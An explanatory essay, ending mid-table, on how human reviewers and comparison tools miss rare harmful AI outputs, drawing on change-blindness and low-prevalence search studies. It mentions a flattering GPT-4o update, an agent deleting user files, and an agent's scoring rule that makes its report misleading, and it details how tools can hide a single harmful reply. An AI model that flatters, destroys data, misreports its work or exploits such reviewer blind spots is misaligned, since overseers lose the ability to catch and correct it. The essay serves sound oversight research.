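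People can also miss a change in the summary if they are attending to something else. Jackson-Nielsen and colleagues asked 50 students to remember one row of white letters and ignore the colorful rows around it. On the eighth trial, the surrounding letters had a much narrower range of colors than before. The students were then asked which of three pictures looked most like the one they had just seen, and 78% chose wrongly. Once judging the range of colors was part of the task, they got it right 84% of the time. A reviewer who is checking replies for factual errors might therefore miss a change in tone across the batch. That inference is moderately strong for features the reviewer could see at a glance, and weaker for tone, which the reviewer has to read the replies to notice.

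### A vague sense that something changed

Before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, some testers said the model felt slightly off. Psychologists have argued over whether people can sense a change before they know what it is. In a flicker experiment that Rensink published in 2004, participants pressed a key when they first detected a change and again when they could identify it. About 30% of them reliably left more than a second between the two key presses. Simons and colleagues objected that these people might have been waiting to see the change again to confirm a hunch. When they raised the cut-off to 1.5 seconds, more than 80% of the people who had seemed to sense changes no longer qualified.

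Howe and Webb (2014), in *Detecting Unidentified Changes*, used the one-shot method to show ten people pairs of portraits in which the woman might have changed one of nine things, such as her hat or her lipstick. In 100 pairs with a change, participants reported a change in 73 on average, identifying it correctly in 60 and picking the wrong item in 13. Howe and Webb used 40 pairs without a change to measure how often people guessed, and calculated that guessing would account for at most 8.7 of the 13. The remaining 4.3 suggest that people sometimes sense a change that they cannot identify.

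A reviewer's vague unease is thus worth following up, though it often turns up no real change. This inference is weak for testers such as OpenAI's, who talked with the model rather than looking at each version for a second and a half.

### Slow changes and several changes at once

Change blindness can occur without an interruption if the change is slow enough. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one object faded in, faded out or changed color over 12 seconds. People were looking for the change the whole time. Other participants saw the original for about 11 seconds, then a quarter-second blank, then the altered picture.

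| How the change happened | Objects added or removed | Objects that changed color |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly, with no blank | 97% found | 92% found |
| Across a blank | 57% found | 41% found |
| Gradually over 12 seconds | 64% found | 31% found |

The difference between the gradual and blank conditions was reliable only for color. Some of the successes were luck, since people who saw only one picture of each pair guessed the change correctly 16–20% of the time. Larger changes were no easier to find than smaller ones.

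Simons and colleagues suggest that people expect a visible change to catch their eye, so they don't bother to memorize the picture. When they expect a blank, they know they will have to remember the picture. One person in a pilot study realized this partway through and began to study the picture at the start, close her eyes, and open them again at the end.

Someone reviewing a series of model updates can use a strategy like hers. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one sees a series of small changes, while comparing the newest version with a fixed older one shows their total. The stronger reason for doing this is that small changes in the same direction add up. The experiment supports it only weakly, because 12 seconds of fading is very different from months of updates.

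Wright and colleagues found that people located a line faster when three of its features changed together than when the features changed one after another in successive views. They think memories of earlier versions of the line fade. Changes spread over time still had an advantage over a single repeated change, so the older memories seem to have helped somewhat. A model update that changes tone, length and layout together might be easier to notice than three updates that each change one of them, but an experiment on colored lines is only weak evidence for this.

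### Appearances and disappearances

Some of the most important changes in a model's replies are omissions, such as a safety warning that the new version leaves out. In several experiments, people noticed new objects more readily than missing ones. In *Behavioural and electrophysiological modulations of onset primacy in visual change detection*, Qiu, Lowe and colleagues (2025) showed people a tabletop with six to nine small objects, then a brief blank, then the same tabletop with one object added or removed. Participants indicated which side had changed. Twenty people without special training were right at least 96% of the time in both cases, but they responded faster to appearances (469 milliseconds) than to disappearances (577 milliseconds).

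Another 14 people were told to prioritize disappearances and practiced mostly on those. In the final test, disappearances took them 69 milliseconds longer than appearances, compared with 108 for the untrained group. The advantage of appearances therefore depends partly on what people are looking for.

Other experiments found no such advantage, or the opposite. Simons and colleagues' participants found 58% of added objects and 62% of removed ones, but the difference was not reliable. In *Detection and identification of change in naturalistic scenes*, Mondy and Coltheart (2000) found that people were better at identifying removals than additions in photographs, but only when no identical object remained in the scene.

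We can't conclude, then, that reviewers will generally miss omissions more often than additions. But Mondy and Coltheart's result suggests a particular risk with refusals. If a model used to refuse 40 of 50 dangerous requests and now refuses 39, the reviewer still sees many refusals and may not notice that one is missing. This inference is weak because the experiment used photographs. Also, unlike a missing object, a missing refusal is usually replaced by a new answer, which the reviewer may recognize as harmful.

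A missing warning can be harder to notice because everything left in the reply may seem to belong there. Hollingworth and Henderson report in *Semantic Informativeness Mediates the Detection of Changes in Natural Scenes* (2000) that people were quicker to notice changes to objects that didn't belong in a scene than to objects that did. Qiu and colleagues' training result weakly supports telling reviewers in advance which warnings each reply should contain, so that they look for missing ones.

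### Overconfidence about noticing changes

People expect to notice changes much more often than they do. In a study by Simons and Levin, an experimenter stopped pedestrians to ask for directions, and two people carrying a door walked between them. Behind the door, a different experimenter took the first one's place. Half of the pedestrians didn't notice, although the two experimenters differed in height, clothing, haircut and voice. Simons and Ambinder (2005) point out that most people who haven't heard of change blindness would confidently say that they would notice. Levin, Momen and colleagues (2000) tested this belief and found that most people thought they would notice changes that viewers very rarely detect.

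People also underestimate how much looking for a change helps them notice it. Beck, Levin and Angelone report in *Change blindness blindness* that people missed more changes when they weren't looking for them, especially in complex scenes, but people asked to predict the results expected no difference.

Reviewers could easily make that mistake in batch review. Someone rating a new version's replies for helpfulness may assume they would also notice if it had become less careful about medical advice. The inference that reviewers will be overconfident is moderately strong, since people make the error with both photographs and face-to-face encounters, but these experiments cannot show how large the error would be with text. An organization could measure it by asking reviewers to predict how many planted cases they will catch and comparing the prediction with the number they report.

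## Experiments on searching for rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in 2005 with displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. Their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as Fleck and Mitroff recount in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment without telling people whether their answers were right. Ten young adults looked for a tool on screens of 3 to 18 objects, such as toys, birds and clothes. They missed 10% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, 19% when one in ten did, and 31% when one in fifty did. False alarms fell from 0.7% to 0.06% of the screens without a tool.

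Another ten people could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, but their corrections reduced this to 10%. Many of their misses were therefore slips, in which someone noticed the tool after pressing the key for "absent". Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, point out that slips have not worked well as a general explanation of the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per screen on average, so a reviewer who approves a reply every few seconds could still make slips, but they are an unlikely reason for missing a problem in a transcript after ten minutes of reading.

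Harmful AI outputs may be much rarer than one in fifty. Very low rates are hard to test in a laboratory, because each participant would have to search thousands of displays to encounter a few targets. Mitroff and Biggs instead used data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, gives the main figures from about 200 million searches. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Of the game's 78 kinds of banned item, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those only 27% of the time.

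In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013), Mitroff and Biggs report that the logarithm of an item's frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection rates between items. On a logarithmic curve, each halving of frequency lowers the detection rate by the same number of percentage points, so a drop in frequency from 0.2% to 0.1% lowers it as much as a drop from 20% to 10%. Players also had less practice at recognizing the rarest items, which may explain some of the misses.

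How often people miss a target depends on how common that kind of target is, as well as on how common targets are overall. In an experiment in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people watching a continuous stream for two targets at once missed the rarer one more often, as people do with separate displays. If 1% of a model's outputs were harmful, and the harm came equally in 20 kinds, a reviewer would meet each kind about once in 2,000 outputs. The inference that reviewers will catch familiar kinds of harm more reliably than unusual ones is moderately strong. The evidence for it comes from several tasks, but none of them involved reading.

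### Two thresholds

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) explains the effect with a model in which a searcher makes two kinds of decision. The searcher attends to one item at a time and weighs the evidence that it is a target. If the evidence exceeds an *identification threshold*, the searcher answers "present" and the search ends. Otherwise the searcher moves on to another item, until the search reaches the quitting threshold and the searcher answers "absent".

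When targets become rare, people want more evidence before they call an item a target (the identification threshold rises), and they give up searching sooner (the quitting threshold falls). Wolfe and Van Wert found that people's criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, while their sensitivity and the time they took to answer "present" did not. A model with only an overall criterion did not fit these results.

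Eye tracking supports both parts of the model. People look at fewer objects per display as targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They are also more likely to reject a rare target after looking straight at it, as Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) note in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

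The following numbers are invented to match the miss rates of 7% and 30% in the 2005 experiment. To find a target, a searcher must inspect it before quitting and then recognize it, so the chance of a hit is the chance of inspecting the target multiplied by the chance of recognizing it once inspected.

| Situation | Inspects the target before quitting | Recognizes it once inspected | Targets missed |
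|---|---|---|---|
| Targets are common | 97% | 96% | 7% |
| Targets are rare, only the quitting threshold moves | 82% | 96% | 21% |
| Targets are rare, only the identification threshold moves | 97% | 85% | 18% |
| Targets are rare, both thresholds move | 82% | 85% | 30% |

If a reviewer behaved like the searcher in the bottom row, persuading them to look longer would cut their misses from 30% to 18%, while persuading them to flag on weaker evidence would cut them to 21%. The criterion c would not show which of these the reviewer needs more, since both thresholds affect it.

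The quitting threshold also depends on how quickly people have been finding targets. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* reports experiments that controlled how long finds took by secretly adding a target to the display partway through a search. In the two-second condition, people gave up on displays without a target more than three seconds (25%) sooner than in a control experiment. They also inspected fewer items than in a four-second condition.

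A reviewer who keeps catching blatant failures near the start of transcripts might therefore stop reading too early when a problem appears late in one. This inference is weak, because the searches in the experiments lasted seconds and the displays had no beginning or end.

### The size of the shift

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, 40–60% of displays contained a target in one set of searches and 1–30% did in the other. The effect sizes are in Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores among participants.

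| Measure | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | Range expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The minus sign means that people needed more evidence to answer "present" when targets were rare. An effect of 1.80 is very large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person searching for rare targets is more reluctant to answer "present" than about 96% of people searching for common targets. The average change in sensitivity was small and could be zero.

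The shift also grew with the difference between the two prevalence levels, by about 0.54 in *g* for every extra 10 percentage points. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between kinds of picture, between time limits, or between novices and professionals.

The average may be too high, though. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish striking results and ignore weak ones. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely reason. They also could not obtain usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria. Most of the experiments they included had rare targets in 2–5% of displays, and few went below 1%. The evidence on targets that appear in one in a thousand displays therefore comes mainly from Airport Scanner.

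Telling people whether each answer was right made the shift larger. Compared with no feedback, this feedback increased the effect size by about 0.97, though the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn from feedback how rare the targets are, since they are nearly always told that "absent" was correct. Feedback given only after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

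Caruso and colleagues conclude that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the low-prevalence effect in workplaces where people get little feedback. AI review is probably one of those workplaces, so the figure of 1.80 is a poor predictor of how far a reviewer's criterion would shift.

### Mind wandering

Dewis and colleagues propose that people miss rare targets mainly because the task is dull and their attention drifts. They analyzed data from 60 people who searched online for a T of a given color among Ls, in 1,420 displays of 16 letters. The T was present in 10% of displays for 27 of the participants and in 50% for the other 33. A quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. Participants got no feedback on their answers, because learning of an error might have led them to blame it on wandering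 thoughts.

As usual, people missed more of the rare targets. When their minds had wandered, they were less accurate both at finding targets and at recognizing that a display had none. Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models of the misses, and the best-fitting model included mind wandering but not prevalence. One measure of fit favored it by a factor of 8 to 10 over the models that included both.

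This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The same models scored almost equally on a different measure, which estimates how well each would predict new data. The estimates within the fullest model still showed a direct effect of prevalence. Each model also included a separate baseline accuracy for each participant. Because each participant searched at only one prevalence, these baselines could absorb much of the effect of prevalence and make it seem unnecessary to include that effect in the model.

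The reports of mind wandering are also somewhat puzzling. The 10% group reported more of it than the 50% group after displays with a target, but not clearly more after displays without one. This difference could be due to chance, or people who have just found a target may feel that they must have been paying attention. In that case, missing a target would be part of the cause of the reports.

The strongest reason to think that low prevalence matters apart from mind wandering is that the two have opposite effects on response times and false alarms. In Dewis and colleagues' data, people whose minds had wandered took longer to answer "absent" and raised more false alarms. People searching for rare targets answered "absent" faster and raised fewer false alarms. Mind wandering also cannot easily explain why people looking for two targets in the same stream miss the rarer one more often, because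 it should impair detection of both.

Dewis and colleagues think rarity causes misses partly by making people's minds wander and partly through some direct effect. If so, their account and that of Caruso and colleagues can both be right. Most of the change in people's answers could come from a shift in criterion, while boredom adds misses in long sessions. Boredom should also lower sensitivity a little, and the pooled estimate is consistent with a small loss. The two accounts conflict only if "primarily" in the title of Dewis and colleagues' paper means that rarity has almost no direct effect, and their data don't establish that.

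Some misses seem to depend on the searcher's momentary state. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, note that people searching for a T among Ls reliably miss 5–10% of targets. They cite work by Li and colleagues in which missing a target once tended not to change the chance of missing it when the same display was shown again. If certain displays were too hard, people should have kept missing the targets in them. Lapses of attention would produce this result, but so would random variation in how long people search before giving up.

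We can infer with moderate confidence that attention will drift in batch review during a long run of harmless, similar outputs, because the monotony comes from the task rather than from the letters on the screen. It is harder to judge how many misses this would cause. Dewis and colleagues note that their participants often found the T even when thinking about something else, and expect that a complex target would be harder to find in that state.

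### When the category widens

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the mix stayed the same did not change their answers. In prevalence-induced concept change, people widen a category as examples of it become rarer.

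The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they asked people to be consistent, and when they paid people to be consistent. It also appeared when people judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. When blue dots became more common, people instead narrowed what they counted as blue.

The last of the seven studies comes closest to AI review. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed scientific studies, which ranged from very ethical to very unethical. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than before. Because participants judged short texts against a moral standard, the study supports a moderately strong inference about reviewers who judge whether AI replies are harmful. It is the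 most direct evidence in this area for written material.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes one explanation, range–frequency theory, in which people judge an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest values they have seen and partly by its rank among recent items. For example, a reply halfway up a scale of harmfulness ranks above half of the replies when they are spread evenly along the scale, but above 90% of them once 90% fall in the lower half. With equal weight on position and rank, its apparent harmfulness rises from 0.5 to (0.5 + 0.9) ÷ 2, or 0.7, although the reply has not changed.

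The effect may not be universal. Albrecht and Spektor cite experiments in which it occurred when people judged the size of women's bodies but not men's. They also trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare, and it erred in the other direction, recognizing every item from the common category but only 61% of those from the rare one. The network had learned from correct labels, so it was more comparable to people who get feedback. It was also far too simple to indicate how a language model would behave as an automated screener.

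### Why feedback can reverse the effect

Lyu and colleagues tested whether feedback determines which of the two effects occurs. In their first experiment, people judged the same kind of dots in two separate runs, one with feedback after every answer and one with none. After 200 dots, the share of blue dots fell without warning from 50% to 10%. Once blue became rare, people called fewer ambiguous dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, had similar results.

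Lyu and colleagues' explanation depends on what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people can still notice how often they answer "blue". As they answer it less often, they may suspect they have become too strict and try to compensate. With feedback, they can see their errors. When most dots are not blue, more of those errors are false alarms, so people become stricter to avoid them.

The order of the runs also mattered. People who had the feedback run first kept their stricter standard in the run without feedback, and in the experiment with shapes they did not widen the category at all. A reviewer's training could therefore affect their judgments after the feedback stops, though how long the effect would last is unknown.

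In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) extended the comparison to visual search. A group of 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when 20% of displays contained one than when 80% did. Another 98 people, who received no feedback, showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms when targets were rare.

Feedback can't be the whole explanation, however, because other people have missed more rare targets without it:

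| Study | Task | Feedback | Effect of making targets rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleck and Mitroff | Find a tool | None, but people knew how common tools were | More misses, fewer false alarms |
| Dewis and colleagues | Find a T among Ls | None | More misses |
| Cox | Find a T among Ls | After every display | More misses |
| Cox | Find a T among Ls | None | No reliable change in misses, more false alarms |
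| Lyu and colleagues | Judge single dots | After every dot | Narrower category |
| Lyu and colleagues | Judge single dots | None | Wider category |
| Levari and colleagues | Judge written proposals | None | Wider category |

Participants' beliefs about prevalence may reconcile some of these results. Fleck and Mitroff announced before each set of displays whether targets would be common or rare, so their participants didn't need feedback to learn this. But beliefs don't explain every result, since people still widened the category after Levari and colleagues warned them that blue dots would become rarer. The kind of task also seems to matter. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments with road hazards and blood cells in which removing feedback eliminated the shift toward "absent" but didn't reliably produce a shift the other way.

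### Which way an AI reviewer might err

A reviewer who passes a harmful AI reply usually learns of the mistake only if someone else finds it. Lyu and colleagues observe that complete feedback is impossible in much real work, because anyone who already had the right answers would not need the reviewer. AI review resembles the experiments without feedback in this respect, which suggests that reviewers may start to flag borderline outputs as real harm becomes rarer.

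Other features of the job also make misses more likely. Reviewers often know that harm is rare, as Fleck and Mitroff's participants did. Their feedback may also be lopsided, because somebody investigates each flag and may report a false alarm, but nobody investigates the outputs that passed. By Lyu and colleagues' reasoning, a reviewer who hears only about false alarms should become more reluctant to flag outputs. This inference is weak because Lyu and colleagues say that the effects of partial feedback are unknown.

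A reviewer could also flag too many items and miss serious harm in the same sitting. Concept change affects how the reviewer classifies borderline items they have read, while quitting early causes them to miss items of any severity, including blatant harm they never reach. Someone could flag a dozen mildly rude replies and overlook an agent that deleted a user's files 400 steps into its run. This is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments combined the two situations.

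The direction of reviewers' errors affects what an organization concludes about its models over time. Suppose a batch of 1,000 outputs contains 50 harmful ones and 100 harmless but borderline ones, and a reviewer flags all the harmful outputs and 10 of the borderline ones. A better model produces 10 harmful outputs, but the reviewer's idea of harm has widened, and they flag all 10 along with 40 borderline ones. The number of flags falls by 17%, from 60 to 50, although the number of harmful outputs has fallen by 80%.

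A reviewer whose criterion became stricter would distort the trend the other way. If they caught 90% of the 50 harmful outputs and later 70% of the 10, with no false alarms, their flags would fall from 45 to 7, a drop of 84%. Harmful outputs actually fell by 80%, so the new model would look slightly safer than it is.

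## Experiments with text, numbers, charts and output-comparison tools

Most of the experiments described so far used pictures, which people can take in all at once, but AI outputs are mostly text, which people read a few words at a time. How far the results apply to text depends on which property of an output the reviewer is judging.

They apply best to what a reviewer can see at a glance, such as a reply's length, a block of code or a red score. They reveal little about how well people catch problems that can be found only by reading. A false date looks much like a true one, and a command that deletes everything in the current folder can differ by a single dot from one that deletes everything on the disk. Experiments in which people see symbols one after another, have to move things to see them, or work with text are better guides to such problems.

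### Numbers in quick succession

Numbers fall between pictures and sentences, since people have to recognize them as symbols but can do so very quickly. In *Extracting Summary Statistics of Rapid Numerical Sequences*, Rosenbaum, Glickman and Usher (2021) showed 100 people streams of 6 or 12 two-digit numbers, at four numbers a second, and asked them to estimate each stream's average. In the first of four experiments, their typical error was 7.7, compared with 14.8 when the researchers shuffled each person's answers among the streams. People did slightly better with 12 numbers than with 6.

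Rosenbaum and colleagues compared two explanations of how people estimate an average. People might remember the highest and lowest numbers and take the midpoint, or they might form a rough impression from all the numbers, so that errors partly cancel. The second explanation fitted most people when they estimated only the average, but only about half when they also judged how spread out the numbers were or how confident they felt.

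In three of the four experiments, people gave extra weight to the highest and lowest numbers. The exception was an experiment in which most streams came from lopsided distributions, where the midpoint would have been misleading. With faces, colors and shapes, people tend instead to discount unusual items, according to *Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations*.

The weight of extreme items also depends on the question. Appelhoff, Hertwig and Spitzer (2022), in *EEG-representational geometries and psychometric distortions in approximate numerical judgment*, showed 30 people streams of ten digits from 1 to 9, half of them red and half blue. In one task, people judged whether the average of all ten was above or below 5. In the other, they judged which color had the higher average. The researchers modeled each digit's influence roughly as follows:

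influence of x = |x − 5|ᵏ, counted as negative if x is below 5

If k is 1, a 9 counts twice as much as a 7, because it is twice as far from 5. The best-fitting k was 0.82 when people averaged one stream, so a 9 counted only about 1.8 times as much as a 7. When people compared two colors, k was 1.82 and a 9 counted about 3.5 times as much. (These figures leave out a slight bias toward larger numbers.)

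To see how this could affect a review, suppose that five replies from each of two models are scored for harmfulness. Model A scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and 8, an average of 4.8, and model B scores 5 on every reply. With a k of 1.82, each 4 contributes −1 and the 8 contributes 3 to the power of 1.82, or about 7.4. Model A's total is then about 3.4 and model B's is 0, so A would seem more harmful although its average is lower. With a k of 0.82, A's total would be about −1.5, and A would seem less harmful.

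A reviewer comparing two models' scores may therefore notice a single terrible score more than a reviewer forming an impression of one model does. This inference is moderately strong for scores that flash past, but weak for a column that stays on the screen, where the reviewer can also sort the scores and go straight to the worst one.

Appelhoff and colleagues recorded brain activity during both tasks. Extreme digits produced stronger responses even in the averaging task, where those digits had less influence on people's answers, although the evidence for that task was weaker. This fits the idea that people can register an outlier and still leave it out of their overall judgment.

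### Charts made from text

A chart can make differences in meaning visible at a glance. *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) uses heatmaps in which each column is one reply and each row is a topic, a writing style or a kind of formatting. A cell's color shows how strongly that feature is present in that reply. A single heatmap can cover 100 replies to the same prompt.

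Refusals were easy to see in one of these heatmaps because their columns were almost empty. In another, which compared six models giving advice, one reply stood out because it contained a block of code. The block held a flowchart, which was unusual but harmless. Alnouri and colleagues present both as demonstrations, so the examples don't show how often other people would notice such columns.

A heatmap can show only the differences that its rows represent. In these heatmaps, the color for a topic depends on the sentence in the reply that best fits the topic, so a reply with a fatally wrong dose and a reply with the right one could both get a dark cell for "dosage". The tool can also average all of a model's columns into one, which would largely hide a single odd reply.

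Histograms have a similar weakness. *LLM Comparator* displays a histogram of the scores that an automated rater gave to pairs of replies. If the tallest bar in such a histogram stood for 300 replies and was 200 pixels high, a bar for one reply would be less than a pixel high, and a reviewer would miss it however carefully they looked.

In a 2018 experiment by Lau and Brady, people judged how varied a group of items was. They seemed to rely on the most extreme items when those items were near where they were looking, but not when the items were farther away. If a reviewer is looking at the middle of a wide chart, an extreme value at the edge might therefore affect their impression of how varied the values are less than the same value in the middle would. This inference is moderately strong because many charts consist of groups of simple marks like those in such experiments.

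### Searching things that have to be opened or turned

In most search experiments, everything is on the screen from the start, but a reviewer working through an agent's transcript has to scroll, open files and unfold the results of the agent's actions. Psychologists call this kind of search *interactive search*. In *No stone unturned*, Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) tested whether rarity has the same effects in it. Participants used a mouse to turn virtual cubes and look for a T on their sides. All the other sides had an L.

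The first experiment used four cubes per display and the second used eight, so people had 24 or 48 letters to check. Each person searched 120 displays and received no feedback after the practice displays. The T was present in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. The analysis covered 103 people in all.

People missed the T more often when it was rare, as they do in ordinary visual search. The evidence for this was modest in the first experiment, where the data were about 3.3 times as likely if rarity mattered as if it didn't. It was stronger in the second, where the ratio was 9.7. But people did not give up sooner when the T was rare, and they turned the cubes just as fast. When there was no T, both groups exposed about 95% of the initially hidden sides.

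Few misses happened because people never turned the T into view. The T had been revealed, or was in plain view from the start, in 96% of the misses when it was common and 92% when it was rare. Dewis and colleagues counted a side as revealed once it was on screen for more than a quarter of a second. They did not track people's eyes, so some people may have turned the T into view without looking at it.

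Of Wolfe and Van Wert's two thresholds, the quitting threshold seems to have stayed the same while the identification threshold rose. Dewis and colleagues also suggest that moving the cubes used some of the attention people needed to recognize the letters. They think people may have been so thorough because they had trouble remembering which sides they had already seen, so they kept turning the cubes to reassure themselves.

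A record that a reviewer opened part of a transcript would therefore be poor evidence that they would have caught a problem in it. This inference is fairly strong, because clinicians also miss lung nodules they have looked at for a long time. It is much less certain that reviewers would be as thorough as the people with the cubes. A thorough search took about 20 seconds with four cubes and 40 with eight, whereas a transcript can take hours to read. Dewis and colleagues expect people to be less thorough in messier searches.

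### What tests of comparison tools measured

Several groups have built tools for inspecting many AI outputs, and some have tested them against simpler displays. Gero and colleagues designed a grid of replies with several kinds of highlighting. One kind gives the same color to sentences from different replies if they share many words and appear at about the same point in each reply. The researchers compared the grid with a plain list in a study of 24 graduate students.

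The students did about equally well with either display when choosing the best of nine rewritten emails and editing it. When they compared 25 replies from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4, they listed more differences between the models with the grid. They also spent longer with the grid, 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8, and students who spent more time tended to list more differences. The grid may therefore have helped partly by keeping them interested.

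Highlighting can also encourage people to skip text. One student said they didn't finish reading a sentence if its color matched one they had already read. Another looked for text with no color, reasoning that it was probably unique. Skipping matching sentences saves time when they mean the same thing, but a harmful sentence can share nearly all its words with a harmless one.

In a separate case study, someone using the grid to review 50 replies noticed that her prompt had failed once. Nobody had planted that failure, so the result doesn't show how often people miss such failures. Gero and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tasks focused on finding outliers.

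LLM Comparator, also from 2024, had been used by more than 400 people at Google by the time its creators described it. The creators also watched six people as each analyzed results from their own models. One participant sorted the replies by score and read those the automated rater had given low scores, partly to check whether the rater was right. Others searched for signs of trouble they already knew, such as "I'm sorry", which often marks a refusal. Sorting brings a harmful reply to the top only if the rater gave it a bad score, and searching for a phrase finds only harm that comes with familiar wording.

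Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, measured accuracy more directly. Their tool, GROVE, draws replies as paths through a network of words. Paths run together where replies use the same or similar words and separate where they differ. People used both this graph and a plain list to answer questions about short descriptions of imaginary monsters and places:

| Task | People in the comparison | Which display gave more accurate answers |
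|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets is more varied | 36 | Graph, by 12 percentage points |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 replies | 26 | List, by 6 points |
| Answer questions comparing two sets of 20 | 40 | List, by 10 points |

The comparisons leave out 11 of the 47 participants in the first study and 18 of the 44 in the second, some of whom ran out of time with one of the displays. Even so, the pattern resembles that found in experiments on ensemble perception. The display that summarized the group helped people judge the group as a whole, but it was worse for details such as how often a name appeared.

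For one question in the second study, participants had to pick out the reply that could not have come from the prompt, with off-topic lines mixed in among the real replies. This was the closest any of these tests came to planting an outlier, but the lines were not harmful, and the published score combines this question with others. Participants also rated how good a sense they had of rare or unusual outputs, and their ratings did not differ reliably between the two displays. In interviews before the studies, researchers who use language models described outliers as rare but especially important for safety.

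Newer tools deal with whole agent runs. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers, who reported runs that could last 19 hours or more. They typically spent between half an hour and more than two hours making sense of the results. In the paper's example, an agent adopts a scoring rule that throws out partly correct answers, and someone who read only the final report could be misled without seeing anything odd.

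Atlas draws a run as a tree of the agent's choices and the options it rejected. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat window and a list of files. They reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the work less demanding. Suh and colleagues think asking the agent for a summary is only a partial solution, because a person has to know what to ask about. Reviewers looking for unexpected harm have the same problem.

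Some tools search for unusual behavior automatically. *Taxi* (2026) describes a system that groups similar steps from many runs and periodically reports surprising behavior in new runs. Once someone understands a fault, the system can also create an automatic check for it in later runs. Transect, the tool from Pilditch and colleagues, puts the findings of several automated checks on one timeline so a reviewer can interpret them together.

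| Tool | Who used it | What the researchers measured or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Gero and colleagues' grid | 24 students | Differences listed, time, and ratings of ease |
| LLM Comparator | 6 Google employees | How they explored their own results |
| GROVE | 131 people in three studies | Accuracy on questions about groups and details, time, and preferences |
| Atlas | 14 researchers | Their ratings of clarity and workload |

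None of these tests measured what share of rare harmful outputs people find. They give fairly strong evidence that a good display helps people understand what a model usually does, but little evidence that the same display would help someone find one harmful reply in a thousand. Reif and colleagues' results suggest that a summary could make such a reply harder to find.

### One harmful reply among 40

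The choice of display affects which harms a reviewer is likely to find. Suppose 40 people ask a model how many 500-milligram paracetamol tablets an adult can take in a day. The usual limit is eight. Each reply is about 100 words long, and one is harmful. Reading them all would be the safest choice for a batch this small, since it would take about 17 minutes at 240 words a minute. The display matters more if the reviewer skims or has a hundred such batches.

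Suppose 39 replies contain the sentence "Do not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours", and the harmful reply has "eighteen" instead of "eight". In a plain list, nothing draws attention to the number, so the reviewer has to read it and recognize that it's wrong after seeing the correct sentence many times.

Software can instead align the replies by their shared passages. Gero and colleagues measure how similar two sentences are with this formula:

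similarity = (words of the first found in the second + words of the second found in the first) ÷ total words in both

The two versions of the warning have ten words each and share nine, so their similarity is (9 + 9) ÷ 20, or 0.9. The software would very likely put them in the same group. In the grid, the harmful sentence would then get the same color as the 39 harmless ones, and a reviewer who skipped matching colors would skip it.

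Gero and colleagues' other layout would reveal the difference. It stacks similar sentences and grays out each word that matches the one above it, so "eighteen" would stay dark in a column of gray. This works only if the replies use nearly the same sentence. If they stated the limit in a dozen different ways, "eighteen" would be one of many dark words.

In GROVE's graph, a word that appears in only one reply gets a small label, and a slider lets the reviewer fade rare words to see the main patterns. Using the slider would fade "eighteen". The program also merges words it classifies as similar in meaning, so it might merge the two numbers.

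A third option is to sort the replies by distance from the group, least typical first. Distance could be 1 minus a reply's average similarity to the other 39, using the same formula on whole replies. Changing one word in 100 changes that similarity by about 0.01. If the distances of ordinary replies ranged from 0.30 to 0.50, the wrong number would hardly affect the order. A reviewer who read only the top five replies would have about a 5 in 40 chance of reaching the harmful one, the same as picking five at random.

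Other unusual replies would give different results:

| Unusual reply | Plain list | Similar sentences lined up | Sorted by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eighteen" instead of "eight" | Hidden unless the reviewer reads the number | Exposed if the other replies use the same sentence | Hidden |
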